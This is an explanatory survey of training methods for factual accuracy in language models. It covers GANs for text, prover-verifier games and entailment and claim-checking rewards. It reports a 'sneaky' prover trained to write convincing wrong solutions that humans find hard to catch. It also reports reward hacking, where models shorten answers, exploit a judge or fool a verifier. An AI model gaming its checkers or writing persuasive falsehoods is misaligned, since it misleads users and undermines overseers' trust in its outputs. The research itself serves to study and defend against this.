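A discriminator can show an image generator which way to change each pixel, but it can't do the same for words. In 2016 researchers got around this by treating the discriminator's score as a reward, but they were trying to make text more natural, not more accurate. Discriminators that were good at recognising machine writing also turned out to be poor at recognising false statements. Some later work therefore trained the discriminator to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, instead of human writing from machine writing.

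"Adversarial training" can also mean training a model on trick questions, such as one about a book that does not exist, so that it learns to handle them correctly. This can be ordinary training on hard examples. But in a GAN and methods derived from it, the adversary is a second model that adapts to the generator as the two take turns training.

### Why the gradient stops at a word

A language model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, picks one, and repeats this for the next word. The discriminator receives only the chosen words. Suppose the model gives "2002" a probability of 40% and "2001" a probability of 35%, and always picks the most likely word. A small change to its parameters might move these to 39% and 36%, but the model would still pick "2002" and the discriminator's score would stay the same. The gradient of the score with respect to the model's parameters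 is therefore zero, so the model has nothing to learn from. The gradient with respect to the chosen word doesn't help either. It may indicate a slight change to "2002", but as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *SeqGAN*, the vocabulary probably has no word that corresponds to such a change.

Researchers tried adversarial training on text to fix a mismatch between pretraining and generation. In pretraining, a model predicts each word from the preceding words in human-written text, but when it generates text, it continues from its own words, including its mistakes. Researchers called this mismatch *exposure bias* and suspected that it caused much of the poor text that models produced. A discriminator scores text that the generator wrote by itself, so training against one should remove the mismatch.

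SeqGAN treats the generator as a policy. The words so far are the situation, the next word is the action, and the reward for a finished text y is the discriminator's score, D(y). If D is fixed while the generator G updates, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y G_\theta(y)\,D(y) = \sum_y D(y)\,\nabla_\theta G_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim G_\theta}\left[D(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log G_\theta(y)\right].$$

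The discriminator's score now only multiplies the gradient of the generator's own probabilities, which are continuous, so training doesn't require differentiating through the choice of a word. The update pushes up a text's probability nine times as strongly when the text scores 0.9 as when it scores 0.1.

One score for a whole text doesn't show which words earned it. To value a single word, SeqGAN has the generator finish the text N times from that point and averages the scores:

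$$Q(y_{1:t-1},\, y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\!\left(y^{(n)}_{1:T}\right), \qquad y^{(n)}_{1:T} \text{ a completion of } y_{1:t}.$$

If four completions after one word score 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, that word gets their average, 0.75. If the completions after another candidate average 0.40, training favours the first word. The method needs many extra samples for every text, but it gives each word its own score.

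Yu and colleagues first trained the generator by ordinary prediction, then alternated between updating the generator and retraining the discriminator on fresh samples. When the generator took many steps between the discriminator's updates, the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading.

The researchers tested SeqGAN on artificial data, poems, political speeches and music. For the poems, 70 experts judged whether a person or a machine had written each of 60 Chinese quatrains. The experts judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human work, compared with 42% of those from a model trained only by prediction and 60% of the real ones. For the speeches, which were in the style of Barack Obama, the researchers used BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words also occur in a reference text. SeqGAN scored 0.556 on three-word runs, and the prediction-trained model scored 0.519. Neither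 test measured whether the text was true.

### Quality without variety

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, argued that much of this apparent progress came from measuring quality alone. A generator that repeats one good sentence for ever gets a perfect BLEU score. A fair comparison also has to measure diversity, and any language model can trade one for the other without further training. The control for this is the *temperature* α, which divides the model's raw scores o before they become probabilities:

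$$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{o_j/\alpha}}.$$

Suppose three candidate words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 78%, 20% and 2%. The model then picks unlikely words less often, so its sentences improve but become more alike. At a temperature of zero, the news model that Caccia and colleagues trained always wrote the same sentence, about a company whose shares "rose 1.5 percent to 1.81 percent".

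The artificial-data test from the SeqGAN experiments shows the problem. A network with fixed random weights, called the oracle, produces the training sequences, and a generator does well if the oracle assigns high probability to its output. The figures below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better. Caccia and colleagues took the GAN scores from the papers that introduced each model.

| Model | Score under the oracle |
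|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Prediction only, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Prediction only, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Prediction only, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

Two years of new adversarial methods had lowered the score from 8.74 to 6.91, but turning down the temperature of an ordinary model gave a better score than any of them. The best score in the table is the least useful because it comes from a temperature of 0.001, at which the model produces little but a single sequence.

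Caccia and colleagues generated text from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. They tried 300 configurations of their own GAN, which combined improvements from several earlier ones, and only 50 of the prediction-trained model. The prediction-trained model still had the better tradeoff throughout. On news text at a temperature of 0.8, it beat LeakGAN on both quality, with a BLEU score of 0.32 against 0.27 on five-word runs, and diversity, with a similarity between its own samples of 0.41 against 0.51 (lower is more diverse). The generator's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The best GANs had long pretraining and the smallest learning rates, which suggests that they did best when adversarial training changed them little.

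BLEU is an imperfect measure of quality. When Caccia and colleagues set the temperature so that generated news matched the BLEU score of real news, the sentences were often incoherent. They had to lower the temperature until the score was twice that of real text to get consistently good samples. Still, the ranking also held for measures based on language models, and two independent follow-up studies they cite reached the same conclusion.

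These were small recurrent networks that wrote sentences without a prompt, so the result is mostly of historical interest. *InitialGAN* (2022) later presented what was, to its creators' knowledge, the first language GAN to outperform prediction training without any pretraining. It was still slow to train, because a GAN must generate text one word at a time during training, while a Transformer, the architecture behind current chatbots, can learn to predict all the words of a passage in parallel. The reward formulation lasted better than the discriminator. PPO and GRPO start from the same gradient, but with a reward model or verifier in place of the discriminator. The lesson about temperature also applies to factual accuracy, since a training method may appear to improve it merely by narrowing the range of what the model writes.

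### What a text discriminator learns

Even a GAN that wrote perfectly natural text might not write true text. People write correct birthdays more often than wrong ones, so a discriminator with unlimited data and capacity would penalise wrong birthdays. But it would have to learn each person's birthday separately, whereas stylistic signs of machine writing recur in every sample, so a real discriminator will probably learn those signs first.

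Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested how much style reveals about truth in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, has had some success at catching human liars, whose language tends to change when they deceive. Schuster and colleagues used Grover, a model that writes news articles and comes with a detector of machine-written news. They gave Grover's generator CNN articles, each with a question about its content, and took the first sentence it wrote as the answer. People discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false, counting an answer as false if it contained any false statement. Schuster and colleagues then removed the sentence containing the real answer from each article and trained the detector to tell true answers from false ones.

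In another test, they altered *New York Times* articles by deleting some occurrences of "not" or "no" and inserting the same number in the places a language model scored as most plausible. One article reported that Betsy DeVos, then the nominee for US education secretary, did not know the difference between two ways of assessing schools, and deleting "not" changed this to say that she did.

| What the detector had to separate | Accuracy |
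|---|---|
| Human articles from ones with a machine-written sentence added | 95% |
| Human answers from machine answers | 83% |
| True machine answers from false ones | 71% |
| Original articles from ones with 10 altered negations | 65% |
| Original articles from ones with 2 altered negations | 53% |

The detector was far better at telling who wrote a sentence than whether it was true. Its 71% accuracy on truth was above the 51% it would get by always choosing the more common label, so style and context provide some information about truth. Part of that advantage came from length, because longer answers have more room for a false statement. A classifier that used length alone reached 56%. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

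Rewarding the generator for text that the detector classifies as human-written would teach it to remove the signs of machine writing from false sentences as much as from true ones. The human results suggest that a detector with access to outside evidence would work better. A volunteer who did the same task as the detector got an F1 score of 0.68, just below the detector's 0.71. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) Another volunteer, who could look things up, got 0.84. With one person in each condition and about 100 examples, the gap may partly reflect differences between the two people, but outside evidence is the obvious explanation.

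Grover is an old model, and a discriminator built from a current language model would contain many more facts. It would probably separate true from false answers more accurately, but because of those facts, not the style of the answers. For a little-known date it had never learned, it would have no more evidence than Grover's detector had.

### Teaching a discriminator what is false

The discriminator can also train on false statements. Colon-Hernandez, Lieberman et al. (2023), in *Adversarial Transformer Language Models for Contextual Commonsense Inference*, tried this on a task where a model reads a short story and infers an unstated fact from one of its sentences. From a story about a hockey match that ends with a goal, the model might infer "the red team, is capable of, winning the game".

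They got past the problem of discrete words without using a reward. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a vector e_i. In place of the vector for the chosen word, their discriminator receives an average of all the vectors, weighted by the generator's probabilities:

$$\tilde e = \sum_i p_i\, e_i.$$

If the generator gives "winning" a probability of 90% and "losing" 10%, the discriminator receives a point nine-tenths of the way from "losing" to "winning". That point moves smoothly as the probabilities change, so a gradient can pass through it. However, the discriminator then trains on blends that don't correspond to any actual word.

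To teach the discriminator to tell true statements from false ones, Colon-Hernandez and colleagues shuffled the statements' subjects and objects and trained it to reject the results. This could produce "the ice, is capable of, winning the game". Shuffling needs no human labels, although a shuffled statement will occasionally be true by accident. They trained three versions with four random seeds each, and tested the discriminators on true and false statements from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge.

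| Training | Discriminator's accuracy | Generator's BLEU score |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, no shuffled statements | 48.1% | 31.3 |
| Adversarial, with shuffled statements | 69.0% | 31.3 |
| Not adversarial, with shuffled statements | 79.4% | 31.5 |

Without the shuffled statements, the discriminator was slightly worse than chance at telling true from false. This fits what Schuster and colleagues found, because training it to recognise generated text had not helped it judge truth. Adding shuffled statements raised its accuracy by 21 percentage points. But the most accurate discriminator was trained separately from the generator, so adversarial training made the discriminator worse. Colon-Hernandez and colleagues suggest that their version of the GAN objective, or the averaging of word vectors, may have been too simple.

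The generator's BLEU scores, which measure how closely its statements match the reference statements, were almost the same in all three versions. Nobody checked whether its statements were true, so shuffling has been shown to improve only the discriminator. Shuffling also produces rather crude errors. A discriminator that rejects "victorious ice" may still accept a wrong year, which is the kind of mistake language models actually make.

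### A game between provers and a verifier

A model trained to get wrong answers past the checker is a better source of realistic errors. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models this way at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, following an earlier proposal by Anil and others. A *prover* writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the *verifier*, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Because the solutions are labelled correct or incorrect, rather than real or generated, the verifier isn't trained to reject correct solutions for being machine-written.

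Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that people could check, a property they call *legibility*. Training that rewarded only correct final answers had made solutions less legible. As this training went on, the prover's solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

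The game aims for two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could produce. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold exactly when the game has a certain equilibrium, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers respond as well as they can. The proof assumes provers that can represent any function, so it motivates the method but does not guarantee these properties for real networks.

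Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns from solutions whose final answers a program has compared with the known ones. Half are correct and half are not. The loss is the Bradley–Terry formula for pairs, with the correct solution as the one that should win.
2. The prover trains by PPO against this verifier. It is one model, and its prompt assigns it a role at random. In the *helpful* role it has to be correct and convincing, and in the *sneaky* role it has to be wrong and convincing.
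3. The round stops when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. The next round starts from the original models, but the verifier's training set now includes solutions from the earlier provers.

The reward in step 2 depends on V′, the verifier's score V minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. If V′ is positive, a solution earns V′ when its correctness fits the role and −V′ when it doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the solution earns −1 either way.

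| Role and solution | V′ = 0.8 | V′ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, correct | +0.8 | −1 |
| Helpful, wrong | −0.8 | −1 |
| Sneaky, correct | −0.8 | −1 |
| Sneaky, wrong | +0.8 | −1 |

The last column means that a correct but unconvincing solution gets no credit, which pushes the helpful prover to write clearly. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first and used the verifier's score only to rank the solutions that fitted the prover's role. It worked worse, in that the sneaky prover did not consistently take longer to succeed in later rounds.

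The verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested it by training fresh attackers that shared no parameters with the helpful prover. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack after the initial round, at least for the 8,000 training steps the attackers were given. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4. One of those attackers was rewarded only with the verifier's score and was not instructed to be wrong, and its attack counted as successful when its accuracy fell below 20%. Such an attacker became mostly wrong just by learning to convince the verifier, which is a very pure form of reward hacking. The known answers in the game's reward kept the helpful prover from doing the same.

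Larger verifiers did not always work better. A verifier the same size as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings were the cause.

More surprisingly, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds, even though the training used no human judgement. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct. The helpful prover still got fewer problems right than the prover trained on correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

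The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge. In early rounds they contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones were mostly sound except for one small flaw, such as an equation that misstated the problem. This finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws that Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge, so the evidence is weaker than for the helpful prover. It is still a reason to be careful with a sneaky prover, although they suggest using one to produce training examples for models that critique other models' work.

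### From arithmetic to facts

Neither Colon-Hernandez and colleagues nor Kirchner and colleagues measured whether adversarial training made a language model's factual claims more accurate. The prover-verifier results are about mathematics, and there are reasons to doubt that they would hold unchanged for factual claims.

The game needs known answers at both stages, to label the verifier's examples and to check whether each solution fits its helpful or sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues chose this easier case and left problems with few or no known answers for later. They cite experiments by Khan and others in which models trained only to be persuasive, without known answers, still helped judges reach the right conclusion in debates. Those debates were mostly about a fictional story, and the arguments relied on verified quotations from it, so the judges had some evidence to check.

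One could play the game with existing sets of factual questions and reference answers, but it is harder to settle what the verifier would learn. Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover and the verifier on separate problems, which works for arithmetic because the skill of checking a step applies to any problem. Knowing one person's birthday, however, doesn't help with checking another's. A verifier that saw only the answers would have to rely on differences in style between the sneaky and helpful provers, which are the same model under different prompts. To judge a fact it has not learned, the verifier would need a document to compare the answer with.

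## How is a model rewarded for staying true to a source it has been given?

When a model summarises a report or answers a question about a document, a checker only has to compare the output with the source. This comparison is still difficult, because a good summary rewords its source and leaves most of it out, while a single "no" can reverse the summary's meaning.

### Comparing extracted findings

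After describing a chest X-ray in detail, a radiologist writes a short summary for the treating doctor. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the radiologist reported a pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung). A generated summary that said "no pneumothorax" scored 0.77 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the radiologist's own summary. A correct summary in different words scored only 0.44.

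To reward the facts instead of the wording, they used a rule-based program that reads a summary and fills in a checklist of conditions, such as pneumonia and pneumothorax. The program does this for the generated summary and for the radiologist's, and the reward is the share of the m entries that agree:

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[v_i = \hat v_i\right].$$

On a checklist of nine entries, a summary that misses one condition and invents another scores 7/9, or 0.78. The summary is checked against the radiologist's summary instead of the source report, so every report used in training needs a radiologist's summary.

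The model was a small recurrent network that had already learned to summarise by prediction. Zhang and colleagues trained it further with the checklist reward, a ROUGE-L reward or both, and kept the prediction loss to preserve fluency. The table gives results on reports from Stanford's hospital. Factual F1 penalises both missed and invented conditions, and a perfect score is 100.

| Training | Factual F1 | ROUGE-L |
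|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 55.9 | 46.6 |
| With ROUGE-L reward | 63.2 | 49.5 |
| With checklist reward | 65.9 | 48.0 |
| With both rewards | 64.5 | 49.3 |

Rewarding word overlap alone produced most of the improvement. One likely reason is that the original model wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its summaries, twice as often as radiologists did, and either reward discourages stock phrases that don't fit the report.

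The same program supplied the reward and the F1 score, so the judgement of two radiologists on 50 reports is better evidence. They found the summaries from the model trained with both rewards more correct than the original model's in 31% of comparisons and less correct in 14%, but less fluent in 33% and more fluent in 7%. Compared with the human summaries, the model's were more correct in 23% of comparisons and less correct in 28%. The checklist records only whether a condition is present, so the model loses no reward for calling a large pneumothorax small. The method also depends on a field having few possible facts, and nobody can write such a checklist for the news.

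### Textual entailment as a reward

*Textual entailment* is a more general test. A passage entails a statement if someone who accepts the passage would conclude that the statement is true. "The minister resigned on Tuesday" entails "the minister resigned", contradicts "the minister stayed in office", and neither entails nor contradicts "the minister resigned over a scandal". An entailment classifier learns from such labelled pairs to estimate the probability that one text entails another. The classifier works on any subject and needs no reference summary. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes a 2018 summariser that used an entailment score as a reward.

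Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded a complete summary y of an article x with the logarithm of that probability, and added a KL penalty:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y) \;+\; \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives a simple result:

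$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.1, the exponent is 9. The original weight of a summary is multiplied by 0.39 if its entailment probability is 0.9, and by 0.002 if it is 0.5. If two such summaries were equally likely before training, the first would end up about 200 times as likely as the second. With α = 0.2, the exponent is 4 and the ratio is only about 10.

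Roit and colleagues tested this on XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. Opening sentences often contain details that the article doesn't repeat, and an earlier study found that only 20% of these sentences follow from the remaining text. A model that imitates them therefore learns to add unsupported details. The researchers started from such a model, with 11 billion parameters, and used a classifier of the same size for the reward. They also tried using the classifier to remove bad examples from the training data. Human raters then judged summaries of 100 articles, with three raters for each.

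| Training | Entailed, according to the classifier | Supported, according to raters | Words that occur in the article | Length (words and punctuation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.9% | 27.3% | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| Imitation, filtered data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 69.2% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 72.1% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 75.0% | 17.7 |

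Raters who had no part in the training found that the share of supported summaries doubled, which makes this one of the more convincing results for such rewards. Filtering the data with the same classifier helped much less.

Even so, the classifier accepted nearly all of the final model's summaries, but the raters accepted little more than half. Of the 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 added a small detail, usually a name, number, place or role. One summary called a man named Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article didn't give his job. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, so more training on the same reward wouldn't remove them. It may have accepted them because it relied on facts from its own training instead of the article.

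### Shorter answers and copied ones

A model can avoid unsupported statements by saying less. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which a summary's verdict changed during training with α = 0.2, mostly from not entailed to entailed. In 27 the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had used vaguer words, such as saying that two astronauts "have returned to Earth" instead of "have landed in Florida". This did little harm to one-sentence summaries. Raters said 78% of the summaries from the model with α = 0.1 covered the article's important points, compared with 62% for imitation. But a model with only 220 million parameters exploited the reward by cutting its summaries to about half the length of the references.

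A model can also raise its score by copying. Every passage entails itself, so a sentence copied whole from the article should earn nearly the maximum reward, even if it is unimportant. Roit and colleagues checked for copying and found little. The final model used more of the article's words, but a measure close to the average length of a copied run of words rose only from 0.79 to 0.98. The KL penalty probably helped by keeping the model close to the starting model, which rarely copied long passages.

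Copying a fragment of the source can also be unfaithful. In one radiology report used by Zhang and colleagues, the findings said that lung disease visible on earlier X-rays was "no longer evident". The model trained only by prediction copied the disease into its summary but omitted that it was gone.

The incentive to say less is much stronger in long answers, especially when the reward is all-or-nothing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, collected web texts of 32,000 to 80,000 characters and had a language model write a question about each. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, split each answer into claims and gave a reward of 1 only if the text supported all of them. It was instructed to quote the text exactly for every claim it accepted. It could deduct up to 0.2 for garbled or repetitive writing and up to another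 0.2 for too little information. Wang and colleagues trained two small models with a version of GRPO without a KL penalty, and tested them on FACTS Grounding, a set of questions about supplied documents. The last column below multiplies factual precision by the number of claims.

| Model | Answers with every claim supported | Factual precision | Claims per answer | Detail level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
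| MiMo-7B, before | 35.0% | 85.2% | 14.2 | 12.1 |
| MiMo-7B, after | 79.4% | 94.0% | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 47.1% | 83.6% | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 79.4% | 93.1% | 4.2 | 3.9 |

The first column exaggerates the improvement because shorter answers contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Suppose each claim has an 85% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A 14-claim answer is then fully supported 10% of the time, and a five-claim answer 44% of the time. Raising precision to 94% increases the five-claim figure to 73%. Real errors cluster in the same answers, so these figures are only a guide, but brevity could account for a large part of the gain. Precision did improve, but MiMo-7B's answers lost more than half of their supported claims. The test also counts a refusal with no claims as correct, and the same judge supplied the reward and scored the test.

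Wang and colleagues called the short answers reward hacking and tried to prevent them. Rewarding answers for having as many claims as the original model's made them longer, but also the least accurate of the variants compared. They also had a judge choose the more informative of the new and original answers, but this barely changed the number of claims. Replacing the all-or-nothing reward with the share of supported claims raised precision only slightly.

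### Evidence spread over a long record

A patient's hospital record can have many sections, and an entailment classifier may lose the relevant one if it receives them all together. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, addressed this while training models to diagnose heart disease. The model reads the record of an intensive-care patient and gives five ranked diagnoses with its reasoning. The classifier compares the reasoning with one section at a time, always together with the patient's main complaint and history, and calculates

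$$\Delta = P(\text{entailed}) - P(\text{contradicted}).$$

The reward uses the Δ furthest from zero. If three sections give 0.3, 0.8 and −0.9, the result is −0.9. If the last were −0.7, the result would be 0.8, and the serious contradiction would not lower the score. This grounding score adds up to 2 points, correct diagnoses add up to 1, and a valid format adds 1. The model trains with GRPO.

Llama-3.2-3B's F1 score for the top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5, and the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported by the record rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. Tamo and colleagues count a diagnosis as a hallucination only if it is wrong and the record contradicts it. By this strict definition, the hallucination rate fell from 11.6% to 2.4%. Most of the gain in accuracy came from rewarding correct diagnoses. F1 reached 57.5 without the grounding score. Adding that score lowered F1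 by three points but raised average grounding from 0.56 to 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Tamo and colleagues got weaker results with Google's Gemma, the other family of models they trained. For Gemma-3-12B, F1 rose from 46.5 to 49.3 and the hallucination rate fell from 14.4% to 10.6%. For comparison, they also trained the models by DPO on pairs of answers that differed in how well the record supported the reasoning. For Gemma-3-4B, DPO led to fewer hallucinations than their own method (5.9% against 7.8%), with almost the same accuracy. Some of that advantage may come from the pairs including answers by other models.

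Tamo and colleagues also repeated the evaluation with a second entailment classifier that was not used in training. All the measures still improved, but hallucinations fell by only 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points across five models, compared with 1.5 to 13.4 points when measured with the training classifier. They suggest that the second classifier is less sensitive because it was not trained on medical data. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the models had learned to produce what the first classifier tends to accept.

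### Faithfulness without dull writing

A model trained only to avoid unsupported statements may become worse at tasks that call for invention, such as writing a story. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, tried to prevent this with a reward model that marks the unsupported passages in a response and also compares its writing with a reference answer. If S is the marked text and y the whole response, the reward is

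$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + R_{\text{writing}} & \text{if nothing is marked,}\\[2pt] -\,|S|/|y| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A response is therefore rewarded for good writing only if the reward model marks nothing in it as unsupported. The usual alternative is to average the faithfulness and writing scores. If the writing score runs from 0 to 1, a faithful response with the worst possible writing averages 0.5, and a response with the best possible writing but 5% of its text marked as unsupported averages 0.475. Training hardly distinguishes the two, whereas HARPO's reward gives them 1 and −0.05.

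The training data also shift from 95% creative writing at the start to 95% summaries and questions about supplied documents at the end. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The hallucination rate is the share of 831 summaries in which the reward model marked anything, and the last two columns are scores on the creative-writing and general parts of the Arena-Hard benchmark.

| Training | Hallucination rate | Creative writing | General tasks |
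|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.7% | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing reward only | 24.3% | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.7% | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 27.5 | 12.4 |

HARPO was the only version that improved on the original model in all three columns, clearly in hallucinations and writing but only slightly on general tasks. Its writing score was well below what the writing reward alone could reach. The order of the data also had a large effect, so the low hallucination rate can't be due to the reward formula alone. Mixing the two kinds of data at random throughout gave a rate of 4.1%, and starting with the faithful tasks gave 9.6%, which is worse than no training.

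Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once, and they measured HARPO's hallucination rate with the same reward model that trained it. On a separate set of human-annotated summaries, this reward model detected only 61% of those with unsupported text. If it missed unsupported text in one of HARPO's responses, that response would receive the full writing reward and count as faithful in the results. The true hallucination rate is therefore probably higher than the reported 1.1%, and nobody has yet checked it with human raters or another detector.

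### When the source is a picture

A model that describes images also has a source, the image itself, but an entailment classifier can't process it. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) presents LLaVA-RLHF, which adapts training on human preferences to models that take both images and text. Its starting model, LLaVA, was trained on only 150,000 synthetic conversations about images, while more than 100 million examples were available for text-only models.

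A reward model that misreads an image may accept the same invented objects as the model it is meant to correct. LLaVA-RLHF therefore gives its reward model accurate captions along with the images. If a caption mentions two dogs on a beach, the reward model can reject a description with three dogs even if it miscounts them in the image. But a caption covers only a few things, so it doesn't help the reward model catch false claims about details it leaves out, such as objects in the background.

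A related method, RLHF-V, has people correct the false segments of a description and trains the model to prefer the corrected version. The two versions differ only in the corrected segments, so training doesn't have to penalise the accurate sentences.

### Quotations and false sources

People can also check text against a source if the model shows them where to look. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, collect passages and write an answer that cites them. With these passages, human judges could avoid what the researchers call "a difficult and subjective process of independent research". The researchers collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers, mostly to questions from a Reddit forum, and trained a reward model on around 16,000 of them.

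WebGPT's best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest reward, without using reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. They also preferred its answers to those of a model that only imitated the demonstrators 68% of the time. When a model trained by reinforcement learning was compared with the same imitation model, people preferred the reinforcement learning model 58% of the time. People judged coherence and usefulness as well as accuracy, so these percentages don't measure how often the answers were wrong.

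*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that attached a quotation to each answer. A constraint on the model's output could guarantee that the quotation matched the document word for word. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The reward model learned from both judgements and from the raters' overall preferences. Answers passed both tests 80% of the time on factual questions and 67% of the time on questions that asked for an explanation. When the model declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest rewards, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

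An accurate quotation can still support a false answer. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned, without checking their reliability. Menick and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, and found that it could choose misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. WebGPT's answers to these questions were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. Tamo and colleagues similarly warn that in medicine, an outdated reference can lead to a well-supported but wrong diagnosis.

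Rewards for faithfulness can discourage a model from correcting errors in its source. If an article gives the wrong year for an event, a summary that repeats the error can earn the full entailment reward, while one that gives the right year contradicts the source and scores lower.

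## How can open-ended answers be rewarded for being true?

A question such as "Who was Marie Curie?" has no source document and no single correct answer. A checker has to find its own evidence and judge many statements in one reply. Most methods therefore split the answer into atomic claims and look each one up. Researchers first used the resulting scores to choose training examples, and later used them directly as rewards.

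### From a biography to a score

Suppose a model writes this short biography:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie, and in 1911 she won the Nobel Prize in Medicine. Her favourite composer was Chopin. Her courage remains an inspiration.

First, a language model extracts the claims. Tong Chen and colleagues published their prompts for this step in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. The model must split any sentence that joins several facts, replace "she" with the person's name so that each claim stands alone, and copy claims as written even if they look wrong. It leaves out opinions and advice. Hedged statements usually still count, so "she may have been born in Warsaw" can produce a claim about her birthplace.

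The next step is to search for passages relevant to each claim. A language model is then given a second prompt to classify the claim as supported by the passages, contradicted by them or undecided. If the search finds nothing about Curie's taste in music, for example, a claim about it is undecided.

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Supported |
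| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | Supported |
| Marie Curie shared the 1903 prize with Pierre Curie | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Medicine in 1911 | Contradicted (it was Chemistry) |
| Marie Curie's favourite composer was Chopin | Undecided |

Factual precision is 4/6, or 67%. The claim about Chopin may be true, but it lowers precision as much as the false claim about the prize does. The score also depends on how finely the extractor splits the text. If it divides the fifth claim into "won a Nobel Prize in 1911" and "the 1911 prize was in Medicine", precision rises to 5/7, or 71%, though the biography hasn't changed.

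The best-known versions of this pipeline differ mainly in which claims they extract and where they look for evidence. FActScore (2023) checks claims against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) uses Google searches, so it can check claims about subjects that Wikipedia covers thinly. VeriScore (2024) also searches Google, but it extracts only claims that evidence could verify, so it would skip the sentence about Curie's courage. A pipeline that kept that sentence would probably find no support for it, and precision would fall to 4/7, or 57%.

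Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that the original VeriScore program takes about two minutes to check an answer. Their training run sampled four answers to each of roughly 4,000 prompts, so checking them one after another would have taken about 22 days. They rewrote the program to process all the sentences and claims of an answer in parallel, which cut the time to less than five seconds per answer, but the checker alone needed 32 high-end graphics processors. Earlier researchers mostly avoided the problem by scoring a fixed set of answers once, before training began.

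### Training on scored pairs

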